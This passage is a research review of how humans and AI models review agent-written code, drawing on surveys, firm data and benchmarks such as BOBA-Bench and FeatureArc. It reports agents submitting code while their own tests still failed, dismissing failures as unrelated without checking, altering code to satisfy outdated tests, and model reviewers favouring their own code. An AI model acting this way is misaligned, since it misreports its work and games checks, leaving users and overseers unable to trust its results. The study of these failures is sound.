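Counts of recorded review leave out people who read the code without commenting or approving it, and they include approvals given after a ten-second look. They also don't measure whether a reviewer understood the code or would have noticed a fault. A team's review is adequate only if few enough faults get past it, and how many is acceptable depends on what the software does, so more accurate counts of comments and approvals still wouldn't show whether the review is adequate.

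To study how review of agent-written code relates to later faults, a team would first need to record who gave the agent its task, who opened the pull request and who else examined it. Companies can collect some of this data. Meta, for example, tracks how long reviewers spend on each diff, though a reviewer can leave a diff open without reading it. The team would then need to follow each change for several months and link it to later bug fixes, reverts and incidents. It would also need to check the reason for each revert, since teams also undo changes for reasons other than faults, which is why Nachuma and Zibran chose not to use reverts as their main outcome.

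Even complete records could mislead if people reviewed the riskier changes, as with RADAR. Assigning changes to review at random would remove this problem. If 4% of changes without independent review and 2% of changes with it contained a serious fault, a trial would need about 1,100 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large companies merge that many in a day. A team could get a quicker but more artificial answer by giving reviewers a mix of correct changes and ones with known faults, then measuring how often they accept the faulty changes and reject the correct ones.

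Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether people understand what they approve. Independent experts choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If a quarter of a laboratory's projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99). If only 5% would fail, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits. The proposal is aimed at AI laboratories, but none has tried it yet.

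Most companies do not yet have any of this information. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked the defects that reached users, and 24% said theirs did not measure code review at all.

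## Whether human reviewers can keep up and still find faults

Because so few companies track defects, researchers have mostly studied the reviewers. They survey developers about how reviewing has changed, or use project records to measure how long reviews take and how often reviewers comment. Both methods show that reviewers are under more pressure. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reports, half of respondents said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI tools, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. It is harder to tell whether reviewers under this pressure miss more faults.

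### Reviewers' accounts at one large company

The most detailed account comes from Newman and colleagues, who studied a large multinational company where developers have wide access to AI. They first interviewed 24 developers, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads. They then based a survey on the interview themes and emailed it to 28,130 people who had recently commented on a pull request. Between late July and late August 2026, they received 2,590 usable responses. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing.

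Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so about 240 to 320 people answered each question about how problems have changed since AI-assisted coding began. The remaining respondents in this table reported no change.

| Problem | Meet it at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
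| Review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| Author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| No evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
| Description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Same mistakes appeared across pull requests | 23% | 24% | 32% |

The first five problems have become significantly more common. In one interviewee's example of subtly incorrect code, AI fixed the reported problem but broke the way people nearly always view their mail. The team noticed only after merging the change. Interviewees said that such changes often build and pass their tests, and that a reviewer needs to know the product well to see what else they affect.

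Review is harder when authors can't explain their changes. One interviewee now asks authors why they did something and is told that the AI did it and they left it that way. Another used to read code less closely when it came from colleagues with a record of writing working code, but now has to examine every pull request as if an intern had written it. Reviewers had used an author's reputation to decide where to spend their time, but it is a less reliable guide when they don't know how much of the work the author did.

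The last three rows are better news. Respondents were evenly split on whether evidence of testing had become scarcer, and they reported fewer poor descriptions, repeated mistakes and ignored review comments. The interviewees, by contrast, had complained of more repeated mistakes and ignored comments. Newman and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they had picked interviewees with heavy review loads, some of whom worked on old code that AI handles badly. The survey is therefore the better guide to the typical developer's experience, while the interviews better reflect the experience of the people who do the most reviewing.

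Descriptions have improved while authors have become less able to explain their code, which makes sense if AI now writes many of the descriptions. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found something similar in open-source projects by following 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents and comparing them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. Descriptions became 76.8% longer, and testing improved somewhat. A long description used to suggest that the author had thought about the change, but an agent can now write one for an author who hasn't read the code.

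These are all people's recollections of how work was before AI, and only 9% of those who received the survey answered it. Overworked reviewers may have been especially keen to respond, or too busy to do so. The study also covers only one company, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Better reviews but no shorter queue

AI also helps with reviewing. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% of respondents had used it to review code, most often to understand a pull request. Of those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% said it had lowered the quality, and 68% said it had made their reviews faster.

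Newman and colleagues tested four measures of AI use and exposure, and none was linked to less difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't. The interviews suggest that the extra work came before the use of AI. One developer built a reviewing agent after realising that reviews alone could fill an eight-hour day.

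The two results are compatible because reviewers can find AI helpful even as their queue gets worse. If AI cuts the time per review by 20% but the number of pull requests rises by 50%, total review time rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2).

The claim about quality is less certain because reviewers don't find out about most of the faults they miss. In the same survey, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried just as often that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. Some of these respondents must also have said that AI improved their reviews, perhaps because it finds problems they would have overlooked, even though they read less of the code themselves.

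### The strategies reviewers found most helpful

Newman and colleagues also asked respondents which strategies, apart from AI review itself, they had used or seen used, and which two had helped most. The right-hand column below is the second figure divided by the first, which estimates how often people who knew a strategy put it in their top two.

| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two | Top two among those who knew it |
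|---|---|---|---|
| Author reviews the change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | about 66% |
| Author gives more context on intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | about 72% |
| Team documents implicit knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% | about 48% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% | about 59% |
| Change must be ready, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% | about 37% |
| Tool blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% | about 61% |
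| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% | about 83% |

The paper's ranking follows the third column, which favours common strategies because more people can choose them. Adjusting for this moves training from near the bottom of the list to the top, although few people had tried it, and moves explaining the author's intent ahead of review by the author. The adjustment is rough, since someone who knows only two strategies has little choice about which to name.

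Review by the author also came first among the strategies for using AI. Here it meant that authors or tools checked a change before a colleague saw it. An engineering manager in the study asks his team to run its reviewing agent before opening a pull request, then runs the same check himself to see whether they did. If the same model wrote the code, the model is reviewing its own work, but the purpose is to spare the human reviewer problems the author could have found.

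Developers ranked two nearly opposite strategies for managing their own attention equally high: concentrating on selected parts of a change and setting aside more time for review. But 57% had become more selective, while only 34% had found more time. A reviewer can decide alone to read selectively, whereas extra time usually has to come out of other work. That is presumably why developers also wanted management to reward reviewing. One said that leaders assume AI can finish a task in 40 minutes and don't allow for the review.

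These rankings show what developers like, and Newman and colleagues caution that perceived helpfulness isn't proof that a strategy works. The next reader will like a pre-review that removes obvious errors, whether or not it also removes subtle ones.

### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use project records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. The records come from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. They cover GitHub activity, entries in Jira (a task management system), calendar events and when each firm adopted AI tools.

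Chen and Stratton's analysis, like Meta's analysis of RADAR's speed, is a difference-in-differences comparison. It relies on firms having adopted agents at different times. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March, while a similar firm has to wait for legal approval and starts in September. From March to September, the second firm's results serve as an estimate of what would have happened at the first without agents. Chen and Stratton think it plausible that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths, because the time needed for security checks, legal approval and pilot projects varies widely between firms, for reasons that have little to do with their growth. The comparison would be misleading if firms tended to adopt agents just as they began a general push for more output.

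The August 2026 version of the paper covers 718 firms up to March. A November version, which Woodruff summarised, covers 655 firms up to August, and its estimates of the effects of adopting agents are larger.

| After a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks (resolved Jira issues) | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline |

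The August version ruled out an increase in finished tasks of more than 12%, but the November estimate is higher. Agents may have improved in the extra months, or the result may depend on which firms are in the sample. The exact effect on output isn't settled, but in both versions firms wrote much more code than they turned into finished work.

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. They found that a larger share of changes needed revision. In the November version, the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% and comments per change by 38.6%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

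Woodruff had written days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without proper scrutiny. After reading the paper, he withdrew that claim and concluded that the typical firm responds by "reading harder." The figures support his retraction better than his new conclusion. The 58.5% increase in the time from the start to the end of a review could come from reviewers being busy elsewhere or authors being slow to respond. Chen and Stratton also estimate that the labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, but with 35.7% more pull requests, that is about 6% more labour for each one (1.434 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06). The average pull request also grew by about 6% (1.44 ÷ 1.357 ≈ 1.06), so if these averages can be combined, reviewers spent about as much effort per line as before.

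Reviewers left about 30% more comments per line, whereas Bodkin and colleagues found a steep fall in the open-source projects of AI developers. Some of the extra comments may come from AI, since 79.1% of the firms have adopted AI review tools, but people still write most of them. Woodruff points out that companies that pay to monitor their engineering may also be more disciplined than others.

There is less evidence on quality. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff takes this and the gap between code and finished work as a sign that reviewers are catching the additional faults and sending them back. This could be right, because more changes need revision. But agents may also split a task into more pull requests or produce work that nobody uses, which would widen the gap without any reviewer finding a fault. The paper has no data on outages,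 but one engineer the researchers interviewed said AI-generated code had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve such code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which studies what happens between writing and releasing software, reaches a similar conclusion about bottlenecks. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic model where the two start out equally important, doubling AI's contribution while human effort stays fixed would raise output by 21%, and unlimited AI would raise it by only 26%.

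Firms are under pressure to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output grows by 57.8% if review stays on its current path, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that firms will pursue the larger increase by approving changes more readily, because this looks the same as better reviewing on a dashboard that shows only the time to approval. Adding reviewers is also difficult, since in 82.8% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code.

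### The evidence reviewers want before they approve

Reviewers say they apply stricter standards to code from AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about pull requests written mainly by people and those written mainly by AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also reports 239 respondents from 31 countries, so the two papers appear to draw on the same survey and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

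About 65% of respondents said they initially trust an AI-written pull request less, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving one. If they are still uncertain at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. If ownership is unclear, 29.3% would pause their review of an AI-written change, twice the share for a human-written one.

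Reviewers also want different evidence for AI-written changes. For these, 55.2% considered it sufficient to reason through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes, and fewer were satisfied with test coverage. They also gave more priority to reading the tests, running the code on their own machines and checking how the change fits the rest of the project. Some would rewrite part of the difficult logic to see whether they got the same result.

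The demand for more evidence is sensible, because an agent's tests can repeat its misreading of the task. A reviewer who works through the last day of the month by hand would find out whether the shop's report includes that day's orders, whatever the agent's tests cover. But such checks take longer than glancing at a coverage figure, and reviewers are short of time. The demand therefore conflicts with the reports of less thorough review. Respondents in both studies may have answered honestly, since Rahman and colleagues asked about standards and Newman and colleagues asked about what happens on a working day.

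Experiments raise more doubt about whether people act on these standards. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. The researchers labelled the revisions as human or AI work and varied their complexity. The label had no statistically supported effect on what the developers accepted, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In a smaller study, Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code, and told only some of them that a language model had written it. The students who were told put more effort into certain checks and did better at the repairs.

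Singh and colleagues' result on complexity is the more worrying one for everyday review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, more developers reported a rise in larger changes than in any other problem, and large changes are often complex. If Singh and colleagues' finding carries over from single revisions to whole pull requests, reviewers will approve more wrong changes even if they distrust AI as much as they say.

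### Weaker review or a different kind of review

These findings could mean that overload has weakened review, so more faults get through. They could also mean that reviewers have stopped checking details that machines can check and now concentrate on whether a change solves the right problem in the right way. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half also said they spent more effort verifying that a change addressed the right problem.

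Some interviewees welcomed the shift. One expected that automating the low-level checks would allow "much richer higher-level review." That would be an improvement on the past, since reviewers at Microsoft seldom raised deep design problems in Bacchelli and Bird's study. Other interviewees said they had begun to review less closely. One had been asked to stay in full control of the code but at some point "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line." In the survey, 56% found review more draining than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it.

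Reviewers may also be paying more attention to design partly because authors do less design work beforehand. In the survey, 44% said that authors now discuss the design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. Some teams do this deliberately, because an agent can build a trial version quickly enough for them to review the design and the code together. But if a reviewer questions the design only because nobody did so earlier, the work has just moved to a later stage, when changing the design takes more effort.

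Awan found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after projects adopted agents, but the same happened in projects without agent activity. Awan attributes the decline in thoroughness to wider changes in software development. Those changes could include the use of AI tools that leave no trace on GitHub, so the comparison is stronger evidence that agents didn't cause the decline than that AI in general didn't.

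Outcomes haven't obviously worsened. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study by He, Agarwal and colleagues, followed a company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review overtook human review, but the share of changes merged and the share later reverted both held steady. This gives some support to the view that machines can take over much of the reading. However, with more changes, the same revert rate means more reverts in total, and the rate doesn't include mistakes that the team hasn't noticed.

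Security flaws are especially likely to escape these measures, because a program with a missing permission check works normally until someone exploits it. A steady number of bug reports is therefore poor evidence that a change is safe. In an older experiment, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment tested people who wrote code with AI, not reviewers or today's agents, but it shows why an author's confidence is also poor evidence of safety.

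The evidence partly supports both interpretations. Reviewers pay more attention to design and intent, and many also read less thoroughly than they want to. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the details they skip. The mail regression came from code that fixed the right problem, so approving its purpose would not have been enough without a person or another check noticing what else it changed.

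### An experiment with planted faults

A company could test the two interpretations by giving reviewers changes whose faults it already knows. It would start with agent-written changes to its own code that experts have confirmed are correct. For each one, the experts would prepare a second version with a single fault that passes every existing test. They would use three kinds of fault:

- **Detail:** the code handles one case wrongly, such as leaving out orders placed in the last hour of the month.
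- **Intent:** the code works but does the wrong thing, such as applying the accounts team's correction a second time.
- **Design:** the code duplicates an existing function, or reads customer data by a route that skips the permission check.

The changes would go into reviewers' ordinary queues, because people who know they are taking a test read more carefully. Reviewers would agree beforehand that planted changes might appear during the next few months, and a hidden block would stop those changes from being merged. Each reviewer would see only one version of a change. The company would randomly assign reviewers either their normal workload or twice as many changes in the same hours. Within each group, half the changes would come with comments from a reviewing agent.

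The main result would be how often reviewers accepted code containing each kind of fault. A rejection would count as a catch only if the reviewer identified the planted fault, since they might have rejected the code for another reason, such as naming. The study would also measure how often reviewers rejected the correct versions, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would look perfect.

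If overload weakens review, busier reviewers should accept more faults of intent, design and detail. If they usefully shift their attention, they should accept more faults of detail but no more of intent or design, and the reviewing agent should catch enough of the extra faults to make up the difference. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the faults of detail under a normal workload and 50% when busy, and that they act on the agent's comments. If the agent catches 60% of the faults that busy reviewers would miss, 20% get through (0.5 × 0.4), which is fewer than under a normal workload. If it catches only 20% of them, 40% get through (0.5 × 0.8), and the shift has made the code worse.

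A large company could run the experiment. The experiment would need about 175 reviews of faulty changes for each combination of workload and kind of fault, or 1,050 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the wrong-accept rate from 40% to 55%. An equal number of reviews of correct changes would bring the total to 2,100, which is ten or eleven for each of 200 reviewers. In practice it would need somewhat more, because reviews by the same person tend to be similar. The experts' time would probably cost more than the reviewers', because the experts would have to write faults as plausible as the ones agents make.

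The doubled workload is only a proxy for the change since AI arrived, because nobody measured these rates beforehand. It also lasts only weeks, while real overload lasts for years and may wear reviewers down or teach them better habits. To check for these long-term effects, the company could repeat a smaller version of the test every few months and see whether the same reviewers' wrong-accept rates rise or fall.

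## Whether an agent's own tests show when it is wrong

Overworked reviewers could safely read less of an agent's code if the agent's own tests showed whether the code works. Agents nearly always run tests before they report a task done, but if an agent misreads the request, its tests can contain the same mistake.

### How code and a test can share a mistake

Suppose the online shop's head office is in New York, and the accounts team closes each month at midnight there. The task description asks for a report that includes orders from the last day of the month, but it doesn't mention a time zone. The shop's server records times in UTC, the international reference time, which is five hours ahead of New York in winter. The agent assumes that the month ends at midnight UTC, and writes this function and test:

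```python
def in_january_report(order):
    return order.placed_at.month == 1      # placed_at is in UTC

def test_order_just_after_month_end():
    order = Order(placed_at=datetime(2026, 2, 1, 2, 0))
    assert not in_january_report(order)
```

The test creates an order from 2 a.m. UTC on 1 February, checks that the January report leaves it out, and passes. In New York, though, it was still 9 p.m. on 31 January, so the order belongs in January's total. The agent sensibly tested the hours around the end of the month, but its code and its expected result are both wrong because they assume the month ends at midnight UTC. More tests based on the same assumption would also pass.

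The test would still fail if a slip made the function look for month 2, either in the original code or in a later change. It checks the code against the agent's understanding of the request, but it can't show that this understanding is correct. That requires an expected result from another source, such as an accountant who knows which month the order belongs to.

### Twenty requests in a row

Researchers can measure how often agents make such mistakes by running hidden tests on work that an agent has reported as finished. The largest study of this kind, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), describes BOBA-Bench, a benchmark made from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, and each chain comes from a stretch of one project's history. Each request corresponds to a change that the project's developers made and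 the tests they added for it. Language models turned those tests into written specifications, and the tests stayed hidden.

The agent receives one specification at a time, along with its code from the previous request. It edits the code, runs any checks it chooses and submits the result. Hidden tests then check the new behaviour and all the behaviour that earlier requests required, but the agent never learns the outcome. The next request arrives in a new conversation, whether or not the last submission passed. This imitates a user who assigns one task after another without checking the results.

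A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. Ten models attempted each chain eight times and completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. The average was 39% under a stricter rule, which also requires that every request succeed on the first try and that no working behaviour break.

The paper's abstract contrasts the 51% with a 95% success rate for requests "taken one at a time," which refers to separate requests, not those inside the chains. The ten models succeeded about 94% of the time when each request started from the developers' own working code. Within the chains, they completed between 66% and 84% of requests.

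Much of the gap between 94% and the figures within chains comes from faults that stayed in the code. The benchmark counts a request as complete only if the code also meets any earlier requirements it had been failing. New faults appeared in 8.6% of requests, and another 18.3% had no new faults but still had an earlier one. Only 27% of the hidden tests that failed at some point passed again later in the chain.

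The gap between 95% and 51% is also less alarming than it looks, because the first figure is for one request and the second is for twenty. An agent that gets each request right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all twenty right only 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). That is close to the average under the stricter rule, and Cuadron and Gupta found that a steady failure rate per request predicts those results well. The low completion rate therefore doesn't prove that undetected mistakes make later work harder, and Cuadron and Gupta had to run separate comparisons to show that.

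### The cost of building on a silent miss

The first experiment tested whether agents' code is simply a worse basis for further work than people's code. The agent attempted a request starting from either its own earlier code or the developers' code. In both cases, the code for each earlier request had passed the hidden tests. Across eleven models, the success rate was about one percentage point lower on average when the agent built on its own code, and never more than 3.6 points lower. Each model had to retry its earlier requests until they passed. Depending on the model, between 40 and 64 of the 140 projects dropped out because it never managed this, so the result applies only to projects where the agent could produce working code.

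The next request failed much more often when the agent built on a silent miss. The table shows the failure rates for the three models with the most complete comparison. It includes only the new request's own tests, so the original fault isn't counted twice.

| Model | After a request that passed | After a silent miss | Same requests as in the previous column, started from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
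| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The last column matters because difficult requests tend to follow one another. For Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the requests after a silent miss were harder than average even for an agent that started from correct code. Subtracting the last column from the one before it removes this effect and leaves the harm from the miss itself, about 9, 15 and 19 percentage points. The difference for Fable 5 is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two are not.

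Someone at the shop might later ask for a chart comparing this January with last January. The agent would build it from the monthly totals, so the chart would repeat the wrong month end, and both features would then need correcting.

### What a passing test run is worth

The agents ran tests before submitting on 97% of requests, but their submissions were only slightly less likely to be wrong when the last run had passed. The hidden tests found faults in 8.3% of those submissions, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. Since 59% of the wrong submissions followed a passing run, these figures imply that about 61% of all submissions did, and that the rest were wrong about 9% of the time.

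One case from the benchmark shows how this can happen to an agent that takes some care. Request 8 in a chain from Cleo, a Python library for command-line programs, asked for three markers that a programmer can place above a function. Two of them had to turn the function into a command even when used alone. GPT-5.6 built all three correctly. Request 9, in a new conversation, asked for all three markers to work together on one function.

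The agent looked for older behaviour it ought to preserve. It saw that the markers were "only just added in the latest commit," which was its own work on request 8, and concluded that nothing depended on them. It rewrote the two markers so that neither created a command by itself. All 41 visible tests for that part of the program passed, and so did the hidden test for request 9, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed. Five of the other nine models completed request 9 without this mistake on their first attempt.

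Faults like this one are common. In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the new feature worked and only earlier behaviour broke. Tests that an agent writes for its latest feature are unlikely to reveal such faults.

Sometimes the agent's tests found the fault, but the agent submitted the work anyway. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 silent misses from five models. In at least 43, the agent's own test output had listed a test that later failed in the hidden check, and that test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

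Writing the tests before seeing any code doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers had four models write test suites from the specifications alone, then ran them on the developers' correct code. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites, depending on the model. The other suites required behavior that the code didn't have, because the model had misunderstood the specification or tested for a detail that the specification left open. The suites rejected 13% to 84% of wrong implementations, but those percentages come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

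### The same models as reviewers

Reviewing the finished code might catch errors that an agent's own tests miss. Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 wrong implementations from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written each one. Reviewers could write and run tests, and had to accept the code, reject it or abstain.

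Overall they were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The last column of the table shows how often a reviewer rejected the incorrect member of a pair and accepted the correct one.

| Reviewer | Wrong-accept rate | Correct-reject rate | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
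| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

Most models accepted nearly everything. The three GPT models rejected more of the wrong code, but they rejected correct code almost as often. If the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, examined 1,000 changes of which 8.6% were wrong, as in the chains, at these rates it would reject about 20 of the 86 wrong changes and about 71 of the 914 correct ones. More than three quarters of its rejections would be mistaken.

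The GPT models reviewed their own code more leniently, accepting 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected far fewer of their own correct implementations than of other models', so they seem to have favored code like their own whether or not it was correct.

The experiment was a hard test because every wrong implementation had already passed the checks of the agent that wrote it. An agent's review might still catch simpler faults earlier. Some of the code was also wrong only because it broke behaviour from an earlier request, and a reviewer who knew only the current request would have had little chance of noticing that. Results differed in studies where reviewing agents had other material, but this experiment is a strong reason not to count a model's approval of finished code as independent evidence that it is correct.

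### One message from outside

The agents could often repair a mistake once they were told they had made one. Cuadron and Gupta repeated the chains, but whenever a request's hidden tests failed, they gave the agent the same specification again in a new conversation. They told it that external verification had failed, but not what the fault was. The agent had one chance to find and repair the fault before the next request arrived.

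The repairs raised the average completion rate from 51% to 59%. GLM-5.3 gained most, going from 46% to 69%, while GPT-5.6 improved by only one percentage point, which could be chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which working behaviour broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points. An agent in a new conversation has to work out again how its code fits together before it can repair it.

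Other versions of the experiment help explain the gain:

- **A fresh start without the message** didn't help, so the improvement came from learning about the failure and not from a second look.
- **Naming the failing tests** helped more than the bare message. When GPT-5.6 could continue its original conversation, it repaired 30% of its mistakes after the bare message and 46% when it also saw which tests had failed. It needed between three and four rounds of the bare message to match this.
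- **False alarms** did little harm when they were rare. For two models that continued their conversations, rejecting one correct submission in ten cost at most two percentage points of completion. Rejecting half of them gave back most of the gain.

An outside check can therefore be useful even if it sometimes flags correct code as wrong and gives no reasons. But the check in these experiments caught every fault that the hidden tests could detect, and few real checks are that thorough. So the gain to 59% is closer to the most a team could expect from a message that gives no reasons than to a typical result.

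### Missing tests and other limits of the benchmark

BOBA-Bench is harsher than most real projects in that its agents worked with test suites that became more and more out of date. When developers finish a feature, they normally add its tests to the project, so anyone who breaks it later will see a failure. In the benchmark, the tests for earlier requests stayed hidden, and agents were told not to modify the existing tests.

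Outdated tests sometimes misled the agents. In a chain of requests from the project lkml, requests 2 and 3 specified output without a colon after a name, but the project's old visible tests still checked for the colon. While working on request 4, Fable 5 found two of those tests failing and added the colon to make them pass, so the output no longer met the earlier requests. In a real project, the developers would have updated the tests along with the feature.

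When Cuadron and Gupta left the earlier requests' tests in the code, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with reliable data. Without the tests, those models had failed only about 5% to 7% of these requests, so the tests prevented more than half of the failures. Some of the gain may have come from function names and conventions that the tests revealed. Even so, this is good evidence that tests help agents avoid regressions when they cover the affected behaviour and someone other than the agent has decided the correct results.

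Some recorded failures may not have been the agents' fault. Language models examined the 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. People haven't reviewed the specifications. The projects are also small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain, and all are in Python.

The simple tool that ran the agents doesn't seem to explain the results. Four of the models also tried some of the chains with three other tools, including OpenAI's Codex, and none completed more chains with any of those tools.

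### Agents that remember their earlier work

Starting a new conversation for every request might also exaggerate the problem, because the agent forgets why it wrote its earlier code. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let agents keep one conversation throughout. Ten agents were given 73 features to build in four programming languages. Each feature had two to ten stages, each extending the work of the last. Hidden tests checked the result, but the agents again received no feedback. They passed 62.7% of first stages and completed 28.5% of whole features.

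The agents' own tests were little better as evidence here. The agent's tests were passing at the end of nearly three quarters of stages. Because some stages were harder than others, Wang and colleagues compared agents working on the same stage. The code passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour 52.9% of the time when the agent's final tests had passed, and 47.9% when they had failed.

The outcome of the previous stage predicted an agent's result far better. In the same kind of comparison, agents passed 72.6% of the time if their previous stage had been correct, and 29.0% if it had not. They almost never noticed the error left by a failed stage. When their tests passed at the end of the stage after a failure, the new behaviour was right only 24.5% of the time. A user therefore learns little from a passing run without knowing whether the earlier code was correct.

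A failing run was uninformative partly because agents dismissed the failure. Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent called the failure unrelated or older than its change in 321. It had first run the same test on the code from before the stage in only 23 of those, though this would have shown whether the failure was old. Some of the explanations were probably correct, since 45% of the stages that ended with failing tests passed the hidden tests, but an agent that hadn't run the comparison couldn't tell which.

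FeatureArc also contains direct evidence of shared misreadings. In 239 stages, the agent started from correct code, its checks addressed every listed requirement, and its last tests passed, but the hidden tests still failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54% of these cases, and missed cases or partial implementations for another 24%. Wang and colleagues examined the first hidden expectation that the code failed to meet in a sample of 60 cases. The specifications stated that expectation outright in 34 of them and implied it in 12 more. The shop's agent could not have learned the time zone from its task description, but in most of the sampled cases the agent had the information it needed and still got it wrong. Clearer task descriptions would therefore prevent only some shared mistakes.

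More complete testing was associated with better results. Within the same stage, code passed the hidden tests 50.4% of the time when the agent's checks addressed every requirement and 38.5% of the time when they addressed only some. That gap is more than twice the one between passing and failing runs. Thorough tests may help, or agents that pay attention to every requirement may just also write better code.

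Regressions made up 44% of first failures in BOBA-Bench, but in FeatureArc, of the runs in which every stage had worked, only 7.3% ended with part of the feature broken. Keeping the conversation may help an agent remember what it has to preserve, although the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and in how regressions are counted.

### Writing more tests

All these figures describe finished work, so they may leave out some of the benefit of testing. When an agent finds a bug with a test and fixes it, the agent submits correct code, and comparing passing runs with failing ones doesn't show that the test helped. To measure that benefit, researchers have to vary how much the agent tests.

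In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests*, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions of four agents so that the agents wrote more or fewer tests while solving problems from SWE-bench. The share of problems solved didn't change significantly. In a wider comparison of six models, each model wrote tests about as often on the problems it failed to solve as on those it solved. The agents also used their tests more to print values and see what the code was doing than to compare results with expected ones.

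This suggests that telling an agent to write more tests may not help much if the agent also decides which results count as correct. The tests may still have had a small benefit that went undetected, and the agents could also run tests that the projects already had.

### Which lines the tests run

In everyday projects, agents' changes often come without tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 532 Java and 4,350 Python pull requests by five agents, taken from the AIDev collection. Of the 4,387 that changed the program itself, 49.6% also added or changed tests.

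They then measured coverage, the share of changed lines that the tests run. Coverage is a minimum standard, because a test can't find a fault in a line it never runs. They could measure it for 213 merged Java pull requests and 1,664 merged Python ones. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines, so continuous integration could pass without running any of the change.

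The agents' own tests helped, though unevenly:

| Pull requests that included tests | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Number measured | 64 | 605 |
| Average coverage by existing tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Average coverage with the agent's tests added | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Share in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

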